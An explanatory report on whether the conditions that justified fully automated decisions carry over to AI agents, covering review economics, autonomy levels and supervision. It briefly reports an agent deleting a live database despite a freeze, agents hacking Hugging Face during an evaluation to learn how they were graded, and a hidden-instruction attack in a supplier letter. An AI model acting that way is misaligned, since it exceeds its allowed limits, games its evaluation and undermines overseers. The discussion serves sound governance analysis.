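# Whether the conditions that favored fully automated decisions carry over to AI agents

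## The five conditions and the choice to remove human review

A decision is fully automated when a machine makes it and carries it out without a person approving it first. Banks approve card payments, airlines set fares, and trading firms place many of their orders this way. People still write the rules and watch the totals. Under human review, a person examines an individual decision or action and can stop it before it takes effect. For example, an insurance adjuster checks a software estimate of car damage before the company pays the customer.

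A common explanation for the spread of full automation is that machines took over decisions that left no time for human review, came in huge numbers, did little harm when wrong, showed their results quickly and relied on uniform data. Whether these five conditions explain the spread is open to dispute.

AI agents have raised the question of human review again. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to pursue a goal. For example, it might search a company's files, draft a supply contract and email the draft to the supplier. These tasks have little in common with a card payment, so the reasons for approving payments without human review may not apply to agents.

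### Removing review and removing people

A firm can stop reviewing each decision and still keep people involved. *Automated decision-making* (Ivanov, 2022) uses three phrases common in this field. Usually, a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" supervises a running system and can step in, and a person "out of the loop" does neither. Full automation covers both "on the loop" and "out of the loop", because in both cases decisions don't wait for human approval. Delegation is a broader term for handing a decision or task to a machine, with or without human review.

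*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. An agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission for a consequential action, and the user may set the conditions for these requests. So an agent with an approver is already fully automated for every action that does not trigger a request. The paper leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless. That outcome is called nominal review, in which review formally exists but rarely changes anything because the reviewer approves almost everything.

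With agents, it is also less clear what counts as one decision. A coding agent may make two hundred edits in an afternoon while a person reads only the finished change before it goes live. The person has reviewed the change but not the individual edits. If the agent also sent emails along the way, nobody reviewed them. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which is a design choice, from whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action itself. A firm can change a setting to require approval for outgoing email, but it cannot make a sent email reversible that way.

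Off switches have a similar limit, since they can prevent further errors but can't undo one already made. Franks (2021), in *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?*, nonetheless argues that the realistic safeguard for fast, large-scale systems is to monitor overall performance and have a switch to halt the process, because people cannot approve every decision fast enough.

UK data protection law has a category close to full automation but narrower. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, covers "solely automated decisions with significant effects" and the safeguards that organizations must provide for them. A spam filter acts alone, for example, but would rarely have a significant effect on anyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

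### The conditions one by one

The simplest of the five conditions is too little time for review. Franks contrasts a cancer diagnosis, which a doctor can confirm over days or weeks, with a self-driving car's decision whether to brake, which must be immediate. If a person had to approve the braking, the approval would come too late to prevent a crash.

High volume is a separate condition from speed, though the two often occur together. An email provider could hold any single suspicious message for an hour while an employee read it, but it handles too many messages to do this for all of them.

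A bounded loss cannot exceed a known, affordable amount. Franks gives the example of offers on a website, where the wrong offer loses perhaps a sale. The loss must be capped as well as typically small, so a decision that usually costs $10 when wrong but occasionally makes the company lose its license does not meet the condition.

Outcome feedback is information that arrives after a decision and shows whether it was right. A system that bids for advertising space gets data within minutes on whether viewers clicked. A system that screens job applicants may not get feedback on a new employee's performance for a year, and it never gets feedback on the applicants it rejected. An automatic check, such as a software test suite, can provide feedback immediately because no person has to review the output.

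Standardized inputs have a fixed format and a known range of values. A card payment, for example, consists of an amount, a merchant code, a card number and a few other fields, whereas a supplier's letter asking to change the delivery terms could contain almost anything.

### Where the list comes from

The list of conditions is a synthesis, and its parts differ in age and in how much support they have. The oldest condition, standardized inputs, descends from the distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions. The usual reference for that distinction is *The New Science of Management Decision* (Simon, 1960), by Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. In LibreTexts' textbook version, *Programmed and Nonprogrammed Decisions*, managers can apply structure and routine to a programmed decision, while a nonprogrammed one is novel and needs thought and attention.

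Simon later listed characteristics of a well-structured problem instead of defining it formally, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The first was a definite criterion for testing a proposed solution. He added that such characteristics generally express a relation between the problem and the power of the problem solver. If he was right, whether a task is structured depends partly on the system doing it. A letter that no program could use in 1973 may be good input for a stronger system.

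In *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, Davenport and Harris (2005) explain why automated decisions took so long to arrive in business. Developers of early expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, found it hard to extract the specialists' knowledge and harder to keep it current. From the 1970s, firms turned to decision-support tools, which helped managers analyze a problem but left them to make the decision and often to carry it out in separate software. By 2005, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the article, companies were embedding automated decisions in the normal flow of work. Systems took in online data, applied codified rules and acted with minimal human intervention.

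People still handled unusual cases even when the goal was full automation. *"No touch" service* (2005), a blog post responding to the article, quotes the article's term for that goal, "no touch" processing, and notes that some exceptions still needed human attention. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists Davenport and Harris's categories, including variable pricing, fraud detection and the routing of insurance claims. In the insurance example, the software handles routine claims and passes unusual ones to human processors. According to the same textbook, automation makes sense if someone can derive an effective algorithm and obtain its data at reasonable cost. *Decision Evolution*, an article in the trade magazine CIO, covers speed, volume and standardized inputs by describing the typical uses as frequent, very rapid decisions in fairly structured domains, with the necessary information available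 online.

The practice of describing automation in levels comes from research on how people work with machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the autonomy levels used for agents to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined that work into a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They separated gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed a different degree of automation for each. A hospital could automate the reading of a scan completely and the choice of treatment not at all. Their criteria for automating further included how reliable the automation was and how serious its consequences could be. They also warned that automation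 changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which is relevant to how well a person reviews a machine that is nearly always right.

In 2016, Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, published a map of tasks in *Harvard Business Review*. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes it as plotting a task's predictability against the cost per mistake. An upward-sloping frontier separates tasks suitable for automation from tasks that need human oversight, so the more a mistake costs, the more predictable a task must be to suit automation. Hasan and colleagues put spam filtering and bidding for display advertisements on the automated side, and driving on the side that needs human oversight.

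Dhar (2018) raised the same two questions in a talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*, asking how often machines err and how serious the consequences are. Tasks can cross the automation frontier, and driverless cars may be an example. Acronym's *BTS: When is it safe to trust AI?*, an account of Dhar's 2025 book, reports Dhar's view that 2025 may look in hindsight like a turning point for them.

Ivanov comes closest to the full list, with four of the five conditions. He argues that keeping people out of the loop best suits quick, standardized and frequent decisions made in a well-defined context, where errors have minor consequences. He omits fast feedback, which has the least precedent in the literature of the five. The best reason to include it is that predictability in Dhar's sense is hard to measure without it.

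### When review pays

A short calculation ties the conditions together. Let p be the chance that the machine's decision is wrong and L the loss if it is. Without review, the firm expects to lose p × L on each decision. Now add a reviewer who catches a share r of the errors in time. The expected loss falls to (1 − r) × p × L, but the firm pays c for the reviewer's work and d for the delay. Review of one decision therefore pays when

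r × p × L > c + d.

The left side is the value of review, and the right side is its cost. Two cases with invented but plausible numbers show how much decisions can differ.

| | Card payment | Supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 0.2% | 10% |
| Loss from an error (L) | $60 | $50,000 |
| Share of errors caught (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worth of review (r × p × L) | $0.06 | $2,500 |
| Cost of review (c + d) | $2 | $200 |
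| Error rate at which review breaks even | 6.7% | 0.8% |

Neither case is close to the break-even point. Review of the payment costs about 33 times what it is worth, and the machine would have to get one payment in fifteen wrong to justify the $2 cost. Review of the contract would be worth its $200 cost even if the reviewer caught only one error in 25. The error rate would have to fall from 10% to below 0.8% before review of the contract cost more than it was worth.

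Time pressure raises d. When a trading opportunity lasts a fraction of a second, waiting for a reviewer forfeits the whole gain from the trade. Time pressure also lowers r, since a reviewer with four seconds per case catches fewer errors than one with ten minutes. If review is impossible, the rule is not enough, because it assumes the machine will act and covers only whether to add a reviewer. The firm must then also check that the benefit of acting exceeds p × L. If it does not, the firm should leave the task to people or not do it at all.

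The condition that losses be small and bounded affects L, the average loss per error. Suppose that one wrong payment in a hundred exposed the bank to a $1 million loss instead of the usual $60. L would rise to about $10,060, and review would be worth about $10 per payment, five times its cost. A firm that had seen only a few dozen errors might well have seen none of the expensive ones and would keep using $60 for L.

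Feedback and standardized inputs help make p low, because developers can correct a system whose mistakes they see. They also make p stable and known. If tomorrow's payments have the same fields and the same range of values as yesterday's, yesterday's error rate is a fair guide to tomorrow's, and feedback shows when the rate has changed. Suppose a faulty update raises the error rate from 0.2% to 5% at a bank handling 100,000 payments a day. The extra loss is $288,000 a day, or more than $8 million if nobody notices for a month. Reviewing each payment would still not be worthwhile, because at a 5% error rate a review is worth $1.50 and costs $2. The bank instead needs someone who watches the totals and can roll back the update, which helps only if outcomes arrive quickly.

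Unlike the other four conditions, volume does not directly affect the choice, because it multiplies both sides of the rule equally. Reviewing a million payments would save $60,000 and cost $2 million, the same ratio as for one payment. Volume matters indirectly, in part because reviewers are scarce. At two minutes per payment, reviewing a million payments a day would occupy more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and a firm that tried to hire them quickly would see c rise or r fall.

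High volume also gives the firm data on its error rate. If the rate is 0.2%, the firm expects two errors in a thousand payments, too few to tell 0.2% from 0.4% with any confidence. In a million payments it expects about 2,000 errors, and if they are independent it can estimate the rate to within a few percent of its value. High volume also spreads fixed set-up costs. Dropping review saves $1.94 per payment, so a system that costs $5 million to build and make safe to run unreviewed pays for itself after about 2.6 million payments. A firm that signs 300 supply contracts a year has far fewer decisions over which to spread such a cost.

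The rule also yields Dhar's frontier. Review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below (c + d) / (r × L). With the contract's $200 cost and r of 0.5, that threshold is 8% for a $5,000 loss, 0.8% for a $50,000 loss and 0.08% for a $500,000 loss. The threshold falls in proportion as the loss rises, which on Dhar's map is a frontier that climbs with the cost per mistake. The calculation also accounts for the reviewer, which the map's two axes leave out. Two tasks at the same point on the map can deserve different treatment, because a competent person can check one in a minute and would need a week for the other.

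The simple rule leaves out the mistakes reviewers make. Suppose the payment reviewer wrongly blocks 1% of good payments, and each one blocked costs the bank and merchant $10 in lost profit. That comes to about $0.10 per payment, more than the $0.06 the reviewer saves, so review would lose money even if the reviewer worked for free.

The values of p and r can differ from case to case. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that automation includes choosing which cases go to the algorithm, and that choosing well requires estimates of both machine and human error for each case. They found that even basic methods of sorting cases improved results on well-studied medical applications. Insurers make the same kind of choice when they pay routine claims automatically and send unusual ones to an adjuster.

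*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) scores the risk of a decision as its impact times one minus the system's confidence, which is close to p × L. In a simulation with 200 runs of 10,000 decisions, two policies each automated about 44% of cases. The automated cases went wrong 12.3% of the time under a baseline policy and 8.8% under one that also screened out cases flagged as low in authority. This difference illustrates why a firm's share of automated decisions is a poor measure of its risk. The data are synthetic, so the figures are no guide to any real firm, and the paper notes that reviewer capacity or a different loss function could change the trade-off.

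Two of the rule's assumptions will matter most for agents. First, the rule treats decisions one at a time, so it understates the danger from correlated errors, which are mistakes that tend to occur together because decisions share a model, data, code or environment. Second, a firm applying the rule will naturally use its own loss for L. This leaves out any external loss, meaning loss that falls on anyone else, unless a law or contract makes the firm count it.

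## The view that agents should and will stay supervised where the conditions fail

If human review pays whenever it saves more than it costs, firms should keep it for much of the work they now want to give AI agents. The supply contract meets none of the five conditions. A lawyer has days to read the draft, contracts are few and varied, and a bad clause can be very costly and go unnoticed until a dispute two years later. Reviewing such contracts saves far more than it costs, so a firm that stops doing it loses money on average. People who hold this view expect such firms to notice the losses and bring the reviewers back.

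A return to review could be slow, because the delayed feedback that makes review valuable also hides the harm from dropping it. Dropping review may also look cheaper than it is. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, list four long-term costs that standard calculations miss: loss of knowledge that employees never wrote down, less ability to cope when AI fails, exposure to later rules requiring human oversight, and loss of public trust.

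Supervision is broader than human review because it includes watching a running system, auditing samples of its work and stopping it, as well as approving individual actions. The claim that agents *will* stay supervised is a prediction about firms, while the claim that they *should* is a recommendation, so either could be right without the other.

### Why firms might keep control

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that AI spreads slowly through work where errors have serious consequences, however fast the underlying methods improve. In earlier research, they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked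 variables.

Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, since developers struggle to anticipate every situation a complex model will encounter. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tests let the model use information from the future. A firm that relied on those tests would have badly underestimated the error rate, p, when deciding whether to keep review.

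Slow adoption does not by itself mean that people will keep reviewing a system's outputs, though. A simple regression can run for decades with nobody approving its outputs. The prediction that supervision will last depends more on a second argument, that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause these outcomes.

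The self-driving example covers only four companies, including Waymo, Cruise and Tesla, and regulators, not customers, took away Cruise's license. The example suggests that caution helps a company succeed, but this isn't enough to support the prediction that agents will stay supervised, because Waymo, the cautious company, still removed the human driver.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that human approval of every action usually becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. Instead, they prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutoffs and systems that pass uncertain cases to a person. Much of what they call human control therefore allows individual decisions to be fully automated. They also accept that firms' self-interest can fail to produce safety when others bear the losses. Races to the bottom were common in industries such as meatpacking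 and steamboats until regulation made firms bear those losses.

Narayanan updated the argument for agents in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: general-purpose, used where stakes are high, and automated. For example, a general-purpose agent can draft a supply contract if a lawyer approves it, and a purpose-built fraud model can block payments by itself.

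The keynote's evidence is that agents' reliability has lagged behind their capability. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team judged reliability by whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, could tell whether they had succeeded, and failed in recoverable ways.

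Consistency matters because an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. In the first case a firm can automate the tasks the agent gets right and send the rest to people, but in the second no group of tasks is safe to automate.

Narayanan added that many companies that rushed to automate with agents are now recognizing the limits, costs and legal liabilities. That fits the prediction that firms will return to review, but it doesn't show how many have done so. The general position has not changed since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organizational change to limit the pace more than AI capabilities do. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, accept that automation is sometimes good but call some attempts to automate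 all human labor "deeply unpromising" on technical and economic grounds.

### Why the risk rises with autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) recommends against full autonomy, whatever firms turn out to do. It describes five levels of agent. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

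They then asked how each level affects values such as accuracy, privacy, security and safety. Unlike an error in a single answer, an error in a multi-step agent can carry over into later steps. Actions that are safe one at a time can be harmful together. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code could cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee. Benefits such as more help and faster work can also rise with autonomy, but Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit that required the top level.

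The paper bases its argument on earlier research, product claims, surveys and case studies, and does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep people in nuclear command, where a single loss could be unlimited, but it is little evidence about whether an agent handling a $50,000 contract needs supervision.

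The paper also defines "fully autonomous" much more narrowly than full automation, as writing and running code beyond preset constraints. An agent that emails suppliers through a fixed set of tools would not qualify, even if nobody approves the emails. The paper's title therefore rules out only the extreme case, but its claim that risk rises as people give up control applies at every level of autonomy.

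Later events gave the extreme case more weight. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. The incident supports the recommendation to supervise agents, but it counts against the prediction that they will stay supervised, because a leading developer had not kept effective control.

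Keeping a human overseer may not be enough either. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents are hard to oversee and that long use of automation erodes the skills overseers need. This lowers r, the share of errors a reviewer catches in the review calculation. Mitchell et al. want developers to give overseers' needs the same priority as agents' capabilities.

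### Five criteria for individual actions

An agent's tasks can mix harmless actions with dangerous ones, so a single level of autonomy for the whole agent is a crude tool. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets limits for each type of action instead. The paper concerns AI that writes, defends and attacks software, but its five criteria apply more widely:

- **Consequence** is how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
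- **Reversibility** is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- **Time-criticality** compares the time available with the time a competent reviewer needs.
- **Verifiability** is whether a check exists that is independent of the model taking the action.
- **Adversarial exposure** is whether an attacker can shape the action's inputs, or whether the action changes the safeguards themselves.

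Ghanem considers reversibility the most important condition. In 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes, and the data could be recovered only because the platform had a snapshot.

A check counts as independent only if it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often the checker misses the agent's errors with how often it misses errors planted separately. If the checker misses 30% of the agent's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and testing it only on planted errors would make it look much more protective than it is.

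The criteria overlap with the five conditions but do not match them.

| Condition | Nearest of Ghanem's criteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for review | Time-criticality | Measures time against what a competent reviewer needs |
| High volume | None | Volume counts only if it would make review nominal |
| Small bounded loss | Consequence and reversibility | Separates the size of the harm from the ability to undo it |
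| Fast outcome feedback | Verifiability | The check can come before the action takes effect |
| Standardized inputs | None | Adversarial exposure covers part of the same risk |

Dropping volume as a condition makes sense, since volume alone does not change whether review is worthwhile. Adding adversaries fills a gap, because standardized inputs gave some protection against attack that agents lose when they read free text. A fraudster can choose the amount of a card payment but cannot write instructions in the merchant code. A supplier's letter, however, could contain hidden instructions for an agent to send confidential files elsewhere.

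Under Ghanem's rules, an action can run with no live supervision only if it is easy to undo, low in consequence, independently checkable and hard for an attacker to influence. Testing software in an isolated environment qualifies. If there is too little time for review and the action is either reversible or checkable, the machine can act within limits a person set beforehand, while someone watches and audits a sample. Blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour fits this category, and approving a card payment roughly fits it too. If errors are serious or hard to reverse and there is time for review, a person must approve the action. When the stakes are high and no independent check exists, the machine may only advise, and this would usually apply to signing the supply contract.

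People always make some decisions themselves, such as changing what the system is for or widening its limits. Ghanem lets each organization decide what counts as "high" or "low", so two firms could apply the same rules and supervise the same agent quite differently.

### Autonomy that agents earn

In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes and academics met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting guidance describes *graduated autonomy*, in which a firm relaxes approval requirements as an agent builds a record of reliability. The firm starts by requiring approval at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers then use data on the agent's performance to decide which approvals it no longer needs. For the rest, people can monitor the agent live, review actions in batches or use other AI systems to help.

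Some financial firms already work this way, according to the chief executive of Taktile, which sells them decision software. He says banks and insurers often automate a few simple cases first and add more as the agent proves accurate (Mills, 2026, *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*). He also warns that a firm can raise its automation rate while approving more bad loans.

One objection to graduated autonomy is that if agents can work without review once they have proved reliable, supervision only delays full automation and does not permanently limit it. Much of the literature concedes this. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined forecasters who expect far faster change. Both sides expected industries to hand tasks to AI gradually, as they became convinced it was reliable enough. They agreed that current AI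 should not control critical systems autonomously, but the forecasters added that handing over important decisions might make sense later, after rigorous proof of safety.

The delay could still be long. In the contract example, where an error would cost the firm $50,000, it needs about 375 contracts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.8% break-even point. At 300 contracts a year, that would take 15 months. If an error would cost $5,000, the firm would need only 38 contracts, about seven weeks' worth. If an error would cost $500,000, it would need about 3,750, which would take more than 12 years.

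Pooling records would greatly shorten the wait. A vendor serving 100 similar firms would see 3,750 contracts in under seven weeks. It would still have to wait for disputes to reveal the bad clauses, and a new version of the model would put the old record in doubt. Reviewers' corrections arrive sooner than disputes, but they are a useful record only if the reviewers are really checking. If review is only nominal, even an unreliable agent would build up a perfect record, and the firm would then remove the review because of that record. Ghanem proposes planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

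A temporary supervision rule can lead to more review over time as well as less. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues score each role for risk and project the scores up to five years ahead. A role that fails the resilience test today may pass later as AI becomes more reliable, so the firm keeps the person for now and reassesses the role. Their projections also let regulatory risk rise, so a role that qualifies for automation now may need a person again in three years. They assumed these yearly changes rather than measuring them.

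A narrower limit on automation may last longer. Ghanem argues that people must still decide what a system is for, answer for its results and be able to stop it, but none of these roles requires approving individual actions. Ghanem also bases the case for them on current law and the current state of AI. The view is therefore much stronger as a claim about the order and pace in which firms give up human review than as a claim that review of any particular task will last.

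### What would count against the view

The prediction would be in doubt if many firms stopped reviewing consequential, open-ended work that still failed the conditions, and did not resume for years. Surveys of whether firms still require approval are relevant, but an approval that never changes an outcome should not count as supervision. If the firms did not lose money, the business argument for review would be wrong. If they lost money and still did not bring reviewers back, the assumption that firms change their behavior in response to losses would be wrong. Where the law requires a person to review the work, as in parts of radiology, continued review would not show that firms want it.

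In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if within a decade companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. A general-purpose, automated agent that was reliable in high-stakes work would be an earlier sign that their view was wrong.

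The recommendation that agents should stay supervised needs different evidence from the claim that they will. It would be weaker if unreviewed agents caused no more harm than reviewed ones on the same tasks, counting harm to people outside the firm. Approving each action would also be hard to defend if auditing a sample of actions caught more errors. Ghanem predicts that audits will catch more at high volume, and says this prediction fails if reviewers keep catching the same share of errors as their caseload grows. Firms abandoning review would not refute the recommendation, and would strengthen the case for requiring supervision by law if outsiders bore the losses.

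## The view that agents can bring open-ended work within the conditions

The supply contract fails all five conditions partly because of how the firm has arranged the work. The firm gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a finished contract. It could instead forbid changes to the liability clause, cap the size of the order and have the agent fill in a standard template. On this view, the five conditions describe how a firm arranges a task, and firms can change the arrangement. Card payments, an earlier example, suit full automation because banks and card networks agreed on a message format, set spending limits and created a procedure for reversing disputed charges.

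On this view, language models allow the same kind of redesign for much messier work. Models turn messy material into structured data, and firms divide long work into small, reversible steps. Automatic checks then give quick feedback on each step, and other models review what people once reviewed, at low cost.

### Structured data and small steps

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that machines can take over any measurable work, routine or not. AI also makes more work measurable by converting unstructured material into structured data. A model can read a supplier's letter and fill in fields for the product, quantity and new delivery date, and ordinary software can do the rest, provided the model fills them in correctly. This fits Simon's point that a problem's structure depends partly on the problem solver.

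Small steps matter because one error can ruin a long task. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

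In one system, each call to a small language model chose a single move in a puzzle. The system repeated each call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the puzzle without an error.

Suppose each vote has a chance p of being wrong and, in the worst case, all the wrong votes agree. The chance that the wrong move wins is then

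p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The experiment required a lead of three votes, and the model's error rate was around 0.1% per move. A wrong move would then win the vote about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the model would make about 1,000 errors.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In the experiment, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and discarding suspicious answers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, so they tested its ability to carry out a plan but not to make one. They leave open whether some important tasks cannot be split up this way.

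A wrong move in a puzzle also harms nobody. In a business, small steps limit losses only if each step risks little or someone can undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they change anything and whether a further action can reverse the change. It calls the resulting ratio a structural property of the task, which the choice of tools determines before the agent starts. That supports the idea that reversibility depends on how the work is set up. For example, a firm can replace a tool that sends emails with one that saves drafts.

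Many current tools make changes that are hard to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% only read information, but of the 203 that can change something, 57% fell into the least reversible class. The labels are drafts and may overstate reversibility, since a reviewer rated 67 of 148 sampled tools as harder to undo than their labels implied. A firm can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

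There is also little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's decisions, and even fewer could undo outside effects such as payments. When an action can't be reversed directly, a firm can try to offset it, for example by charging back a mistaken refund, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this can also fail.

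### Verifier's law

The case for automatic checks draws on "verifier's law", the idea that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. AI researcher Jason Wei named the law in 2025 and describes it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. In one common training method, a model makes many attempts and a checker scores each one, so a good checker gives the model a lot to learn from. Wei lists five properties that make a task checkable, and fast outcome feedback covers only some of them.

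| Property | Meaning | Does fast outcome feedback ensure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | No. People can dispute a result that arrives quickly |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | Partly. Feedback may take minutes or days |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Usually, if the data arrive automatically |
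| Low noise | The check closely tracks real quality | No. A click on an advertisement is a weak sign of a later sale |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions | No. A fraud report gives only a yes or no |

Wei's checks, like those in Ghanem's criteria, can come before an action takes effect. Firms can make a task easier to check by preparing something to check it against. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a thorough set of tests for a program. A table of agreed prices would make invoices easier to check in the same way. Some tasks remain hard to check. For example, finding out whether a new diet is healthy takes years, even if proposing it was quick.

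Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to check, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law also concerns training. It gives a reason to expect a low error rate on checkable tasks, but a firm must still work out how much the remaining errors cost.

### Cheaper machine work and machine review

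The price of AI work is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower but still rapid fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

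Suppose a case needs $1.30 of model work, including review by a second model, and $2 of human review. If model prices fall 13-fold each year, the model work costs 10 cents after one year and less than a cent after two. Human review still costs $2, so its share of the total grows from 61% to 95% in the first year. A firm then has a stronger reason to drop human review, or to spend more on machine checks. Benchmark prices are an imperfect guide, because finished work also involves retries, software upkeep and exceptions that people handle.

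Models can also be better reviewers than busy people. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among a coding agent's requests for approval. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while a reviewing model caught 89%. However, the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

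Reviewing can also take less computation than doing the work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, found that OpenAI's code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When the reviewer was given less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a small reviewing model at the coding-tool company Cursor that blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

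Catalini and colleagues accept that machine work is getting cheaper but doubt that machine review can replace human review. They expect human checking to become the bottleneck and firms to profit by releasing work that nobody has properly checked. Using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors.

### An invoice dispute, arranged two ways

Suppose a packaging supplier bills a customer for 500 boxes at $4.20 each. The customer emails to say that the agreed price was $3.90, that 40 boxes arrived crushed, and that late delivery cost it a $3,000 sale. It wants the supplier to put all this right.

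In the open-ended version, the supplier gives an agent access to its mailbox, contracts and payment system, and tells it to resolve the dispute fairly. The agent could refund too much, promise a discount for years or admit legal liability in an email. If the agent has a 10% chance of making an error, an error loses $2,000 on average and a reviewer catches half the errors, review saves an average of $100 per dispute. A review costs $15, so the supplier should keep the reviewer.

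The redesigned version has four parts:

- **Extraction.** A model reads the email and fills in a form with the invoice number, the quantities, the prices and the reason for each claim. Software checks that the invoice exists and the sums add up.
- **Matching.** Ordinary software compares the form with the contract and the delivery record. It finds a $150 overcharge, and the driver's note of 40 crushed boxes supports another $156.
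- **Capped refund.** The system credits the $306 to the customer's next invoice. It can credit at most $500 per dispute and $40,000 a week across all customers. It cannot refuse a claim, so the $3,000 claim goes to an employee.
- **Audit sample.** Each week, employees compare 20 of about 200 automatic refunds with the original documents.

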